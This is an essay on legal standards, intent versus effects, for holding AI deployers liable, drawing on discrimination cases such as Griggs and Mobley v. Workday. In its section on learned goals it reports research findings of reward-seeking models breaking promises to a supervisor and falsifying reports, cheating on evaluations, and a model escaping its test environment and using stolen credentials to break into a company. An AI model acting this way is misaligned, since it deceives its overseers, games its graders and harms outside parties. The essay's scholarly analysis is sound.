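# Effects-Based and Intent-Based Standards for Holding AI Deployers Accountable

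## What does it mean to judge conduct by its effects or by its intent?

Legal rules about harmful conduct differ in what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. Under an effects-based standard, harmful results can establish a violation without proof of a state of mind, though the defendant can often argue that the conduct was justified. An intent-based standard requires proof of a state of mind, such as purpose, knowledge or a shared plan. An objective standard of conduct, such as a driver's duty to take reasonable care, compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the actual person was thinking.

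These standards are much older than computers, but artificial intelligence creates problems for both. An AI system's deployer is the company, such as an employer, bank or trading firm, that uses it on other people or in a market. Its developer is the company that builds or trains it, and one company can be both. Training can leave a system pursuing goals that nobody wrote down, so it may do harm that neither company wanted or noticed. A court applying an intent-based standard may then find nobody liable, while a court applying an effects-based standard may hold a well-meaning deployer liable.

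### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how much blame they carry. The usual American reference is the *Model Penal Code*, a draft statute from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It has no legal force of its own, but many legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part, as Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains. From most to least blameworthy, with strict liability added at the bottom, the rungs are:

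- Purpose: the person consciously wants the result.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but ought to have been aware of it.
- Strict liability: the person caused the harm, and having taken care is no defence.

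Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the top two levels, purpose and knowledge, with cars in *Borden v. United States* (2021), an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. Someone who drives straight at a hated neighbour acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and drives on anyway acts with knowledge, although he would have preferred a clear road. Recklessness and negligence involve a different kind of fault. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* summarises Kagan's reasoning that reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk of injury.

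The most important break on the ladder of culpability is between recklessness and negligence, because negligence is not an intent-based standard. A prosecutor must prove that a reckless person was aware of the risk, but negligence requires no proof of the person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court classed negligence as an objective standard because liability depends on what a reasonable person would have thought.

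Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of a higher state of mind satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't. This makes it harder to escape liability by refusing to look. The Code allows strict liability, which it calls "absolute liability", only for minor offences and for offences defined in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

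### One hiring model, six standards

Suppose a firm uses a model to screen job applicants. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the model passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women to interview. A rejected woman sues. The standard the court applies determines what she has to prove and whom she can hold liable.

| Standard | What she must prove | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone chose or kept the model in order to hire fewer women; an email might show it | The firm, if the aim was its manager's; the developer, if the aim was its engineers' |
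| Knowledge | A company was practically certain that the model would reject women more often, perhaps from its own tests | Whichever company knew |
| Recklessness | A company was aware of a serious risk, say from a warning that the training data came mostly from men, and went ahead | Whichever company ignored the warning |
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have tested the model and dealt with the gap | The firm, if it deployed carelessly; the developer, if it designed or trained carelessly |
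| Effects-based, with a justification defence | The model caused the gap | The firm, unless it shows that the model measures what the job needs |
| Strict liability | The model caused her loss | Whichever company the rule names, however careful it was |

No single statute offers her all six. For a claim like hers, American employment law mainly offers disparate treatment, which requires intent, and disparate impact, which depends on effects. A real case shows how much the choice between them matters.

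In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Derek Mobley's effects-based claims against Workday, a software company, proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination based on race and age. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and that every application had failed. He sued Workday but none of the employers. His effects-based claims required him to allege a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them, and his failure to get any of the jobs, across many industries, made all three plausible. Mobley supported his claims of intentional discrimination by arguing that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but Judge Rita Lin ruled that mere awareness of adverse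 consequences does not amount to intent to discriminate.

That ruling decided only whether the allegations were sufficient for the claims to proceed, not whether the tools discriminated, and Lin left Mobley free to ask to revive the intent claims if evidence of intent emerged. The ruling does establish that a firm in the table's "knowledge" row does not commit intentional discrimination under American employment law merely by carrying on after seeing the gap in its own test results.

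Fields of law differ on whether knowingly causing harm counts as intending it. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as assault, treats a person who knows that harm is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes this rule from the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law. The *Model Penal Code*, by contrast, defines "intentionally" to mean only "purposely". Because "intent" covers only purpose in some fields and both purpose and knowledge in others, anyone who proposes an intent-based rule for AI has to specify which meaning they are using.

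### Results alone are seldom enough

The effects-based standard in the table gives the firm a defence, as such standards typically do. The leading American example came from a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 Duke Power employed Black workers there only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. When the company dropped that policy, it required a high-school diploma for transfers out of the labour department. It also required new employees outside that department to pass two aptitude tests, starting on the day the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

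A court of appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind Duke Power's job requirements and ruled for the company. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court did not dispute that finding, and it noted as a sign of good faith that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. But it ruled for the workers because Congress had aimed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as their motivation. Good intentions could not justify requirements that kept Black workers out and were unrelated to the job.

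The Court allowed an employer to keep a requirement that produced unequal results if it was a business necessity. The employer had to show that the requirement had a manifest relationship to the job. Duke Power failed to show this because it had adopted its requirements without meaningful study, and employees who had neither taken the tests nor finished school were doing the same work well. Had it shown that the tests predicted performance, it could have kept them despite the unequal results. An effects-based standard of this kind comes close to requiring reasons, because once the claimant has proved the harm, the defendant must explain it.

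### How courts find intent

Nobody can directly observe a defendant's state of mind, and defendants rarely put a culpable one in writing. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated this lack of direct evidence as normal. Judges and juries infer state of mind from what a person did, what the person knew at the time and what followed. Gervais and Nay argue from this in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been simply a description of what someone was thinking. They cite a Virginia case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

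The idea of intent has to be stretched further for companies, because a company has no mind to inspect. As Gervais and Nay describe, courts convict corporations by attributing one employee's state of mind to the whole organisation, or by adding together what several employees knew. A corporate deployer's "intent" is always constructed from its employees' states of mind in this way.

Effects therefore matter under both kinds of rules. In a disparate impact case, the gap between men and women is part of the violation, while in a disparate treatment case it is only evidence, and the claimant must persuade the court that it shows a discriminatory purpose. A gap that grows after managers have discussed it is stronger evidence than one nobody has measured. Even suggestive facts may not be enough to prove purpose. Duke Power introduced its tests on the day the new law took effect, yet the lower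 courts found no discriminatory purpose, so its workers would have lost under an intent-based standard alone.

### Whose intent?

Arguments about AI and intent often confuse three questions that can have different answers: what the deployer intended, what the developer intended, and whether the system itself can intend anything. In the hiring example, the firm may have wanted only to get through applications faster. The developer may have wanted a model that picked the kind of people past managers had hired. The model's tendency to reject women may have come from patterns in those managers' decisions, without anyone intending it.

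At the hearing in Mobley's case, Lin used a hypothetical to show the difference between developer and deployer. A vendor sells employers a tool that it knows will screen out every graduate of a historically Black college, and the employers do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. The vendor is not an employer, so unless the statute covers it in some other way, the district court observed, it appears that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor intended it.

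Lin answered that federal discrimination statutes cover "any agent" of an employer, and that a vendor becomes one when employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. Someone who sells spreadsheet software does not become an agent merely because an employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty. But an agent normally works under its principal's direction, and employers can neither inspect a vendor's decision rules nor supervise them as they run. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right to control is enough even if nobody exercises it, and that employers keep this right because they can audit the tool, override it, switch off features or end the contract. That seems a fair account of what a large employer could do, but it is less convincing for a small one that has bought a subscription and cannot audit the tool.

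Scholars disagree about how much it matters that AI systems lack human intentions. Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They would have courts either presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions or hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard. Gervais and Nay think the premise matters less, since the legal system already assigns intent to entities without minds and could do the same for a system's goal-directed behaviour where that served a purpose. Both pairs would hold people and companies liable, rather than the system itself.

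### Why legal systems keep both families

One argument for requiring a guilty state of mind is that punishment expresses condemnation, and most people think that someone who set out to cause harm deserves more of it than someone who took care and was unlucky. Another is that the requirement protects liberty. If people could be held liable for results alone, they would avoid lawful conduct that is close to what the law forbids. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

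The Supreme Court acted on that worry in *Counterman*. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of them imagining her death, and Colorado convicted him on the ground that a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Court vacated the judgment and required proof of at least recklessness, because speakers who are unsure where the line falls, fear that a court will get it wrong, or dread the legal bills may hold back lawful speech. It acknowledged that some people who make real threats will go free because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. It declined to require purpose or knowledge because each stricter standard prevents more convictions and protects less additional speech. The strength of the deterrent effect remains open to question, and a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), calls the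 courts' understanding of it limited and narrow.

Ayres and Balkin argue that these concerns don't apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They are right about the program, but liability falls on the deployer, who does respond to legal risk. A firm that fears a lawsuit over any gap in outcomes may abandon an accurate and lawful model. How much weight this risk deserves probably depends on what the model is used for. The Court noted in *Counterman* that commercial speech is less vulnerable to chill than most other speech, and a résumé filter seems closer to commerce than to political argument.

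Effects-based rules support compensation and prevention, and they make violations easier to prove. A worker rejected because of a useless test loses the same wages whether or not anyone intended the harm. A company that is liable for results has a reason to look for problems before they hurt anyone, whereas under a rule that requires knowledge, it may be safer not to look. Evidence is also easier to get, because a claimant can count rejections without having to prove what anyone intended. The employer must then justify the practice, since it chose the practice and is in the best position to know why.

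Legislators can also combine the two standards, using effects to determine whether there was a violation and intent to determine how severe the penalty is. American copyright law works this way. A copyright owner can establish infringement without proving intent, as Ayres and Balkin note, but a court can award statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful.

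## What changes when a system's goals are learned and not specified?

In a conventional computer program, a person writes the rules and can later explain them. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) contrasts two programs for university admissions. The first multiplies an applicant's test score by 10 and grade average by 6, adjusts for the difficulty of the applicant's school, and admits the top tenth. A rejected applicant could read that rule and ask the programmer to defend it. The second program receives past applicants' scores and the university's decisions, and learns from them how to distinguish admitted applicants from rejected ones. Its programmer can explain how it learns, but may be unable to explain why it rejected a particular person.

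### How training works

A developer starts by choosing examples and an objective function, the score that training pushes up or down. Bathaee's simplest illustration is a model that predicts how fast people can run a mile:

Predicted time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

Training aims to minimize the error, which is the gap between predicted and actual times. It tries values for A, B and C, measures the error over hundreds or thousands of people, and adjusts the values to reduce it. The developer then tests the finished formula on people who weren't in the training data. People chose the inputs, the examples and the measure of error, but training set the final values of A, B and C.

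A large neural network learns in much the same way, with billions of adjustable numbers instead of three. The numbers work together, so an engineer usually can't point to one and say what it does.

The training objective depends on the kind of system. Developers first train most language models to predict the next piece of text, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives the example of a DeepMind program that played Atari games for points and discovered a tunnelling strategy.

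Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well on the examples, whether for a good reason or a bad one. The resulting behaviour can differ from what anyone wanted in at least three ways.

### An objective that measures the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial software to find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product sold by the company Optum. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost. Sick people generally cost more to treat, which makes cost a plausible proxy for illness, but Black patients have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. A model reproduces that difference more closely as its cost predictions become more accurate.

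The error mattered because the score guided who got help. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the software automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment in a care programme and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on their doctors' advice. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

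*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers' findings came from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased*. When the researchers retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 percent, the trade site HealthExec reported. Most of the bias therefore came from the choice of what to predict, which could be changed.

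### A shortcut within a sound objective

A developer can also choose the right thing to predict and still get a model that predicts it from the wrong clues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia detector from 2018 that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of features of the disease. Such a shortcut works as long as some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, and it can fail when the detector is used at a new hospital.

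In discrimination law, the worrying shortcuts are proxies, which are permitted inputs that correlate with a protected trait. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model to predict who will stay longest in a job. If people with employment gaps have tended to leave sooner, the model may give applicants with gaps lower scores. It may then reject more women, because women are more likely to have gaps, even though sex is not one of its inputs.

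Bathaee's example is a tool that recommends criminal sentences after training on years of past ones. If judges used to sentence Black defendants more harshly, and zip codes track race, the tool may come to base its recommendations on zip code. This shortcut overlaps with the problem in the health algorithm, because biased past sentences are also a poor measure of the right sentence. A list of the most influential inputs may not explain a particular recommendation. Bathaee points out that employment status, for instance, might decide one defendant's case and make no difference to another's.

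### A goal that only looked right in training

Sometimes a model learns to pursue a goal other than the one its objective rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Nobody notices because the two goals coincided during training. In an early experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, published in 2022, a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. The difference didn't affect its score as long as running right led to the coin.

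Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for a similar problem in language models. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's output. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what people want.

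To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped those preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could succeed only by breaking that promise.

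The test used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap also widened in a test of whether the model would falsify regulatory reports.

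The experiments also included choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later snapshots of the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders, or over a fictional EU law. When two of those other authorities conflicted, the model's choices changed much less over training, so it is unlikely that the model had just become more responsive to anything it read.

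The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the researchers could not say why. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Snapshots without safety training are also a poor guide to how often a finished product would behave this way, but released models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

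### Hilbert's case for tracing intention

Hilbert argues that none of this breaks the link between a harmful output and human intention. Every learning system starts with an objective that some person chose, and people make deliberate choices at every later stage. He has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he wants to show courts whom to hold responsible without asking whether machines have minds. He divides the process into five layers.

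| Layer | Who acts | What they choose | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Investors and developers | What the system optimises for | Its basic capabilities, tendencies and known failures |
| Training | Developers | Data, design and feedback | The same |
| Deployment | Providers and deployers | The use, the audience, the instructions and the safeguards | Whether the system suits that use, and what they told people about it |
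| Use | Users | Prompts, including deliberate misuse | Their instructions |
| Continuing care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Failing to act on warning signs |

Hilbert compares a model's output to the roll of a die. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show, while someone who makes an ordinary die chooses only the range of possible results. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped through training. Hilbert would place each participant on the usual legal scale from purpose down to negligence, according to how specific their intention was and what they knew, or should have known, about the rare bad results. A court would then determine whose choices caused the harm and divide the liability.

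The health algorithm suits this method well. Someone decided to predict cost, and a court could ask why, what else they considered and whether they checked the results by race. When a system learns a shortcut, there may be no such decision to examine. Nobody designed the pneumonia detector to identify hospitals, but someone chose the X-rays and could have tested the detector on images from other hospitals.

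A learned goal is the hardest case, because tracing the system's behaviour back to its objective function leads to a goal the system isn't pursuing. Hilbert replies that such behaviour still results from human goals interacting with the training environment. He thinks that whoever set a goal bears more responsibility when a system serves it in an unexpected way. He cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI tested a model's hacking ability with its safety classifiers switched off and a good benchmark score as its only task. The model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unaffiliated company, Hugging Face. Hilbert's argument is persuasive in this case, because people had removed the safeguards and made the score the only aim. It is weaker when a developer rewarded the right behaviour, tested carefully and still got a model with a different goal.

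### Is a foreseeable kind of harm enough?

Many legal tests require intent to cause a particular harm, which is different from choosing an objective. There is no sign that whoever chose to predict cost wanted sick Black patients to miss out on help. A constitutional claim of discrimination against an American government body would fail on those facts because, as Bathaee explains, the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal effects are not enough without discriminatory intent. In Mobley's case, even alleged awareness of the effects did not amount to intent.

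Hilbert answers that it is enough if deliberate decisions made a category of output a foreseeable risk, even if nobody intended the specific output. One of his examples is a companion chatbot that told a teenager, who later killed himself, to "come home" to it. Encouraging suicide was not its objective, but Hilbert says its makers designed it for intimacy, left out safeguards and offered it to vulnerable users.

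That answer works for negligence and product liability, where courts ask what risks a company should have foreseen, but it does not meet an intent-based standard. Hilbert's phrase "knew or should have known" blurs the distinction between recklessness and negligence. In practice he uses intention to find out who made a choice, then mostly judges the choice by an objective standard of conduct. He partly concedes this when he writes that the functional intent he has in mind is sufficient for tort and agency law. He also overstates how far the courts have gone when he describes a company in Mobley's case as having been held liable, because the judge had only let some of the claims proceed.

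Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the category of harm. Every harm is foreseeable if the category is "the software makes mistakes", and almost none is if the category is the exact chain of events. Hilbert would have courts work at "the appropriate level of generality", which leaves them the hardest part of the decision, choosing that level. Published research makes it harder to claim that some categories of harm were unforeseeable. A developer that trains a health model on cost today can hardly claim to be surprised by the result, and the same has been increasingly true of reward-seeking since July 2026.

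In Hilbert's view, the chain of intention would break only if a system could rewrite its own objective function and adopt goals that did not come from any earlier human input. He says that no existing system can do this, and that using one model to generate another's rewards lengthens the chain without breaking it. But a system can depart from its objective without rewriting it. The program that ran past the coin did this even though its objective stayed the same throughout training. A pricing system that learned to keep prices high without being told to would raise the same difficulty.

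### How much of the black-box argument survives?

Bathaee, a lawyer with a degree in computer science, thought that the law's tests of intent and causation would fail for learned systems. He called a black box "weak" if an expert can probe it and roughly rank its inputs by importance, and "strong" if even that is impossible.

He imagined a firm that trains a neural network to make money on the stock market and gives it price data, news feeds and a Twitter account. The network starts placing and withdrawing orders at high speed, and reposting news articles before and after its trades. A stock then crashes within seconds, the network profits, and investors sue for fraud. The designer can truthfully say that he asked only for profit, never told the network to repost anything and doesn't know what the reposts contribute, and no written instructions exist that would prove him wrong.

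Tests that look for the reason behind a decision have the same problem. Suppose a dominant software company uses AI to remove slow features from a product, and the AI removes one that a rival depends on. A court may be unable to tell whether the AI removed it because it was slow or because removing it would hurt the rival. Bathaee argued that causation tests fail too, because negligence law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and a reasonable person can't foresee what a system will do if its creator can't.

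The causation argument has held up least well. A court can ask whether it was foreseeable that a trading program with a Twitter account might post something misleading, without asking whether anyone could have predicted the particular trade. Bathaee's own remedy takes a similar approach, keeping the traditional tests for transparent systems under human supervision and relaxing them as supervision and transparency decrease. For an opaque system that runs unsupervised, he would ask only whether it was reasonable to deploy it at all. If it wasn't, the creator or user would be liable even for harm they could not foresee. This brings him close to Hilbert, though they start from opposite positions. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that words such as "autonomous" and "unexplainable" mislead tort lawyers, and that the main difficulty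 is how many people's conduct lies between the technology and the harm.

Evidence has turned out to be easier to get than Bathaee feared. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' actual health, without having to explain each score. Researchers can also now look inside some models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Such findings describe a tendency across many cases but seldom explain why a system turned down a particular person.

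Hilbert accepts that opacity still leaves claimants without enough proof, because they have to show what a company should have done differently inside a system they can't inspect. He would presume a defect whenever a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and let the company rebut the presumption by showing that it took adequate care. Bathaee had proposed a similar shift in the burden of proof for cases that depend on the reasons for a decision. Neither proposal helps when a rule requires proof that someone wanted the harm and nobody did, so Bathaee is still right that such a rule will miss most harm from learned behaviour.

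### What a deployer can know and control

Most methods for finding out what a model has learned are available only to its developer. Højmark and colleagues had to retrain copies of o3, which they could do because OpenAI took part in the research. A hospital or employer that rents access to a closed model can't do this, and it usually can't see the training data or change the objective. A deployer with enough expertise could try the experiment on a model with published weights, as the researchers did with gpt-oss-120b, but few hospitals have that expertise.

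A deployer does know how it uses a system. A hospital holds its patients' diagnoses and can check whether equally sick people get equal scores. It can test an X-ray detector on its own images before relying on it. It also decides what to do in response to a score. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data elements besides cost to select patients. Optum was partly right, since doctors' advice did count for patients in the middle range. But a sick patient whose score fell below the 55th percentile would not have been flagged for a doctor's advice. And a doctor who saw a low score might not have known that it could reflect years of undertreatment.

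Checking results is least useful when a system's goal is learned, because a reward-seeking model may do well on every test it treats as graded. A deployer has more control over what such a system can do than over its goal. Bathaee's trading firm could have chosen not to give its system the Twitter account, and a company that uses an AI agent can limit its credentials, keep records of its actions and require a person to approve the risky ones.

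A deployer can also preserve evidence. Bathaee warns that unless someone keeps a copy of the model as it was when it made a decision, no expert can later change its inputs to find out what the decision depended on. A deployer that rents its model generally cannot copy it, so its contract would have to require the developer to keep a copy.

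## How does an effects test for discrimination work when a model makes the decision?

Congress and the American courts developed the rules of disparate impact for diploma requirements and written tests. Most of those rules carry over to models, but it is less clear what counts as the "practice", whether accuracy justifies a gap between groups, and how hard anyone must look for a better model.

### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

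Workers have been able to challenge a job requirement for its unequal results since 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs* that an employer must show that such a requirement is related to the job. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court added that workers could defeat even a job-related test by showing that another selection method would serve the employer's interests without a similar racial effect.

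The Court then eased the employer's burden in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), holding that an employer had only to produce evidence of a business reason, which the workers had to disprove. Congress reversed that in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. The employer must now prove that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Act allows punitive damages, and compensation for harms such as distress, only for intentional discrimination. A worker who wins on effects alone can get back pay and a court order.

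Regulators and courts also applied the test to other fields. A federal regulation applied it to lending from 1977 until regulators withdrew it in 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court extended it to housing by five votes to four. A Dallas non-profit had complained that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court reasoned that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose.

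### The three steps with numbers

Suppose a firm's model screens 400 men and 200 women, passing 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. A second model predicts job performance equally well but would have passed a slightly different group.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Ratio of rates | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 | 2.6 |
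| Second model | 116 of 400 (29%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.86 | 1.0 |

A rejected woman begins by showing a disparity and identifying the practice that caused it. In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that they would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The current model's ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, well under 0.8.

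The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be luck. To check, a statistician supposes that the model passes men and women at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate is 160 out of 600, or 26.7 percent. The standard error, which measures how far apart the two groups' results would typically fall by chance, is then:

√(0.267 × 0.733 × (1/400 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.038

That is 3.8 percentage points, and the actual gap of 10 points is about 2.6 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. The Supreme Court suggested in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation.

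The two measures can give opposite results. If the same percentages came from 40 men and 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap would fall to 0.8 standard errors. If the second model screened ten times as many people, its ratio would still be 0.86, which passes the four-fifths guideline, but its gap would rise to 3.3 standard errors. Almost any gap is statistically significant when a model handles millions of applications, so the size of the gap is more useful for large systems.

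Once the woman has shown the disparity, the firm has to justify the model with evidence that people with higher scores do the job better. The table contains no such evidence, but a study of employees the firm hired earlier might. If the firm can't provide any, it loses without the second model being considered.

If the firm does have that evidence, the woman can still win by pointing to the second model as a less discriminatory alternative. It would have passed ten more women and four fewer men, and an alternative doesn't have to remove the gap. The firm might object that it would have to interview 166 people instead of 160, but that is a weak reason for keeping the larger gap. Under the 1991 Act the firm is liable if it "refuses to adopt" the alternative, though it could argue that it can't refuse a model nobody had shown it.

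### Which part of the system is the practice?

The 1991 Act requires a claimant to link the disparity to a particular practice, with one exception: if she can show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, she may challenge the whole process. That exception suits a neural network, whose inputs work together. It suits the rest of the hiring process less well, because a firm can usually separate the model's score from the cut-off it chose and from what recruiters did next. Each of these can create a disparity. A firm that updates its model every month may also argue that the claimant's statistics describe a different version from the one that rejected her.

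An employer can't excuse a biased filter by correcting for it later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this final result was no defence against claims by people who had failed the exam. By the same reasoning, a firm whose recruiters hire equal shares of men and women must still justify a résumé model that screened out a larger share of women than men.

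### Is accuracy a justification?

A deployer can readily defend a learned model because training selects for accurate prediction. Barocas and Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that courts might accept this defence too easily, since a model that predicts a legitimate job outcome looks job-related almost by definition. Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that an employer should have to show more than a statistical correlation.

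Kim's view seems right, in part because the target that a model accurately predicts may itself be biased. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost well but illness badly. A hiring model that predicts managers' ratings has the same weakness if the managers underrated women.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide poor performance for the smaller group. In the example, a model could be right about 85 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women and still be 80 percent accurate overall. If the firm reported only the overall figure, the court would learn little about whether the model measured women's ability to do the job.

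### Searching among equally good models

Developers can usually train many models that perform about equally well overall but make different decisions about individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that, because of multiplicity, a developer who has never looked for a model with a smaller gap between groups is probably using one with an avoidable gap. They would require the companies that build and use the models to do this search. Title VII puts the burden of showing a less discriminatory alternative on the claimant, who usually has neither the training data nor the model.

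A search can establish whether a less discriminatory model exists only among the kinds of model it covers. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for simple linear credit models. It either finds a linear model with a smaller disparity that still meets the lender's performance requirements or certifies that none exists. The certificate doesn't cover more complex models, which could still meet those requirements with a smaller disparity.

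*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) identifies a problem with defining such an algorithm. A model may look fairer and equally accurate on the data used to find it, then lose that advantage with new applicants. The paper concludes that a purely numerical definition won't work and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. It also finds mathematical and computational limits on the search for less discriminatory models, but judges them weak. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) is named for a related danger. If a company tries hundreds of models and reports the one with the best fairness score, that score may only reflect a lucky sample.

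Upstart, an online lending platform, faced this problem in practice. Under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's lending model and found an alternative with smaller disparities for Black applicants. When the final report came out in 2024, Upstart and the firm still disagreed about how much measured accuracy a lender should have to give up. The worked example avoids that dispute by making the two models equally accurate. Real alternatives seldom are, and a difference of a fraction of a percentage point may be smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

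The search therefore adds an objective standard of conduct to an effects-based rule. When a court asks whether a company looked hard enough and gave up enough accuracy, it is comparing the company's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's case has taken these rules further than any other American lawsuit over AI hiring. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because he had not identified the specific practices behind the disparity. He filed a new complaint with details of his applications. He had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose qualifications, he alleged, mirrored those of the contract role he already held there.

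In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the effects-based claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin saw no legal difference between handing the job of rejecting applicants to software and handing it to a person. She rejected Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find candidates and Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

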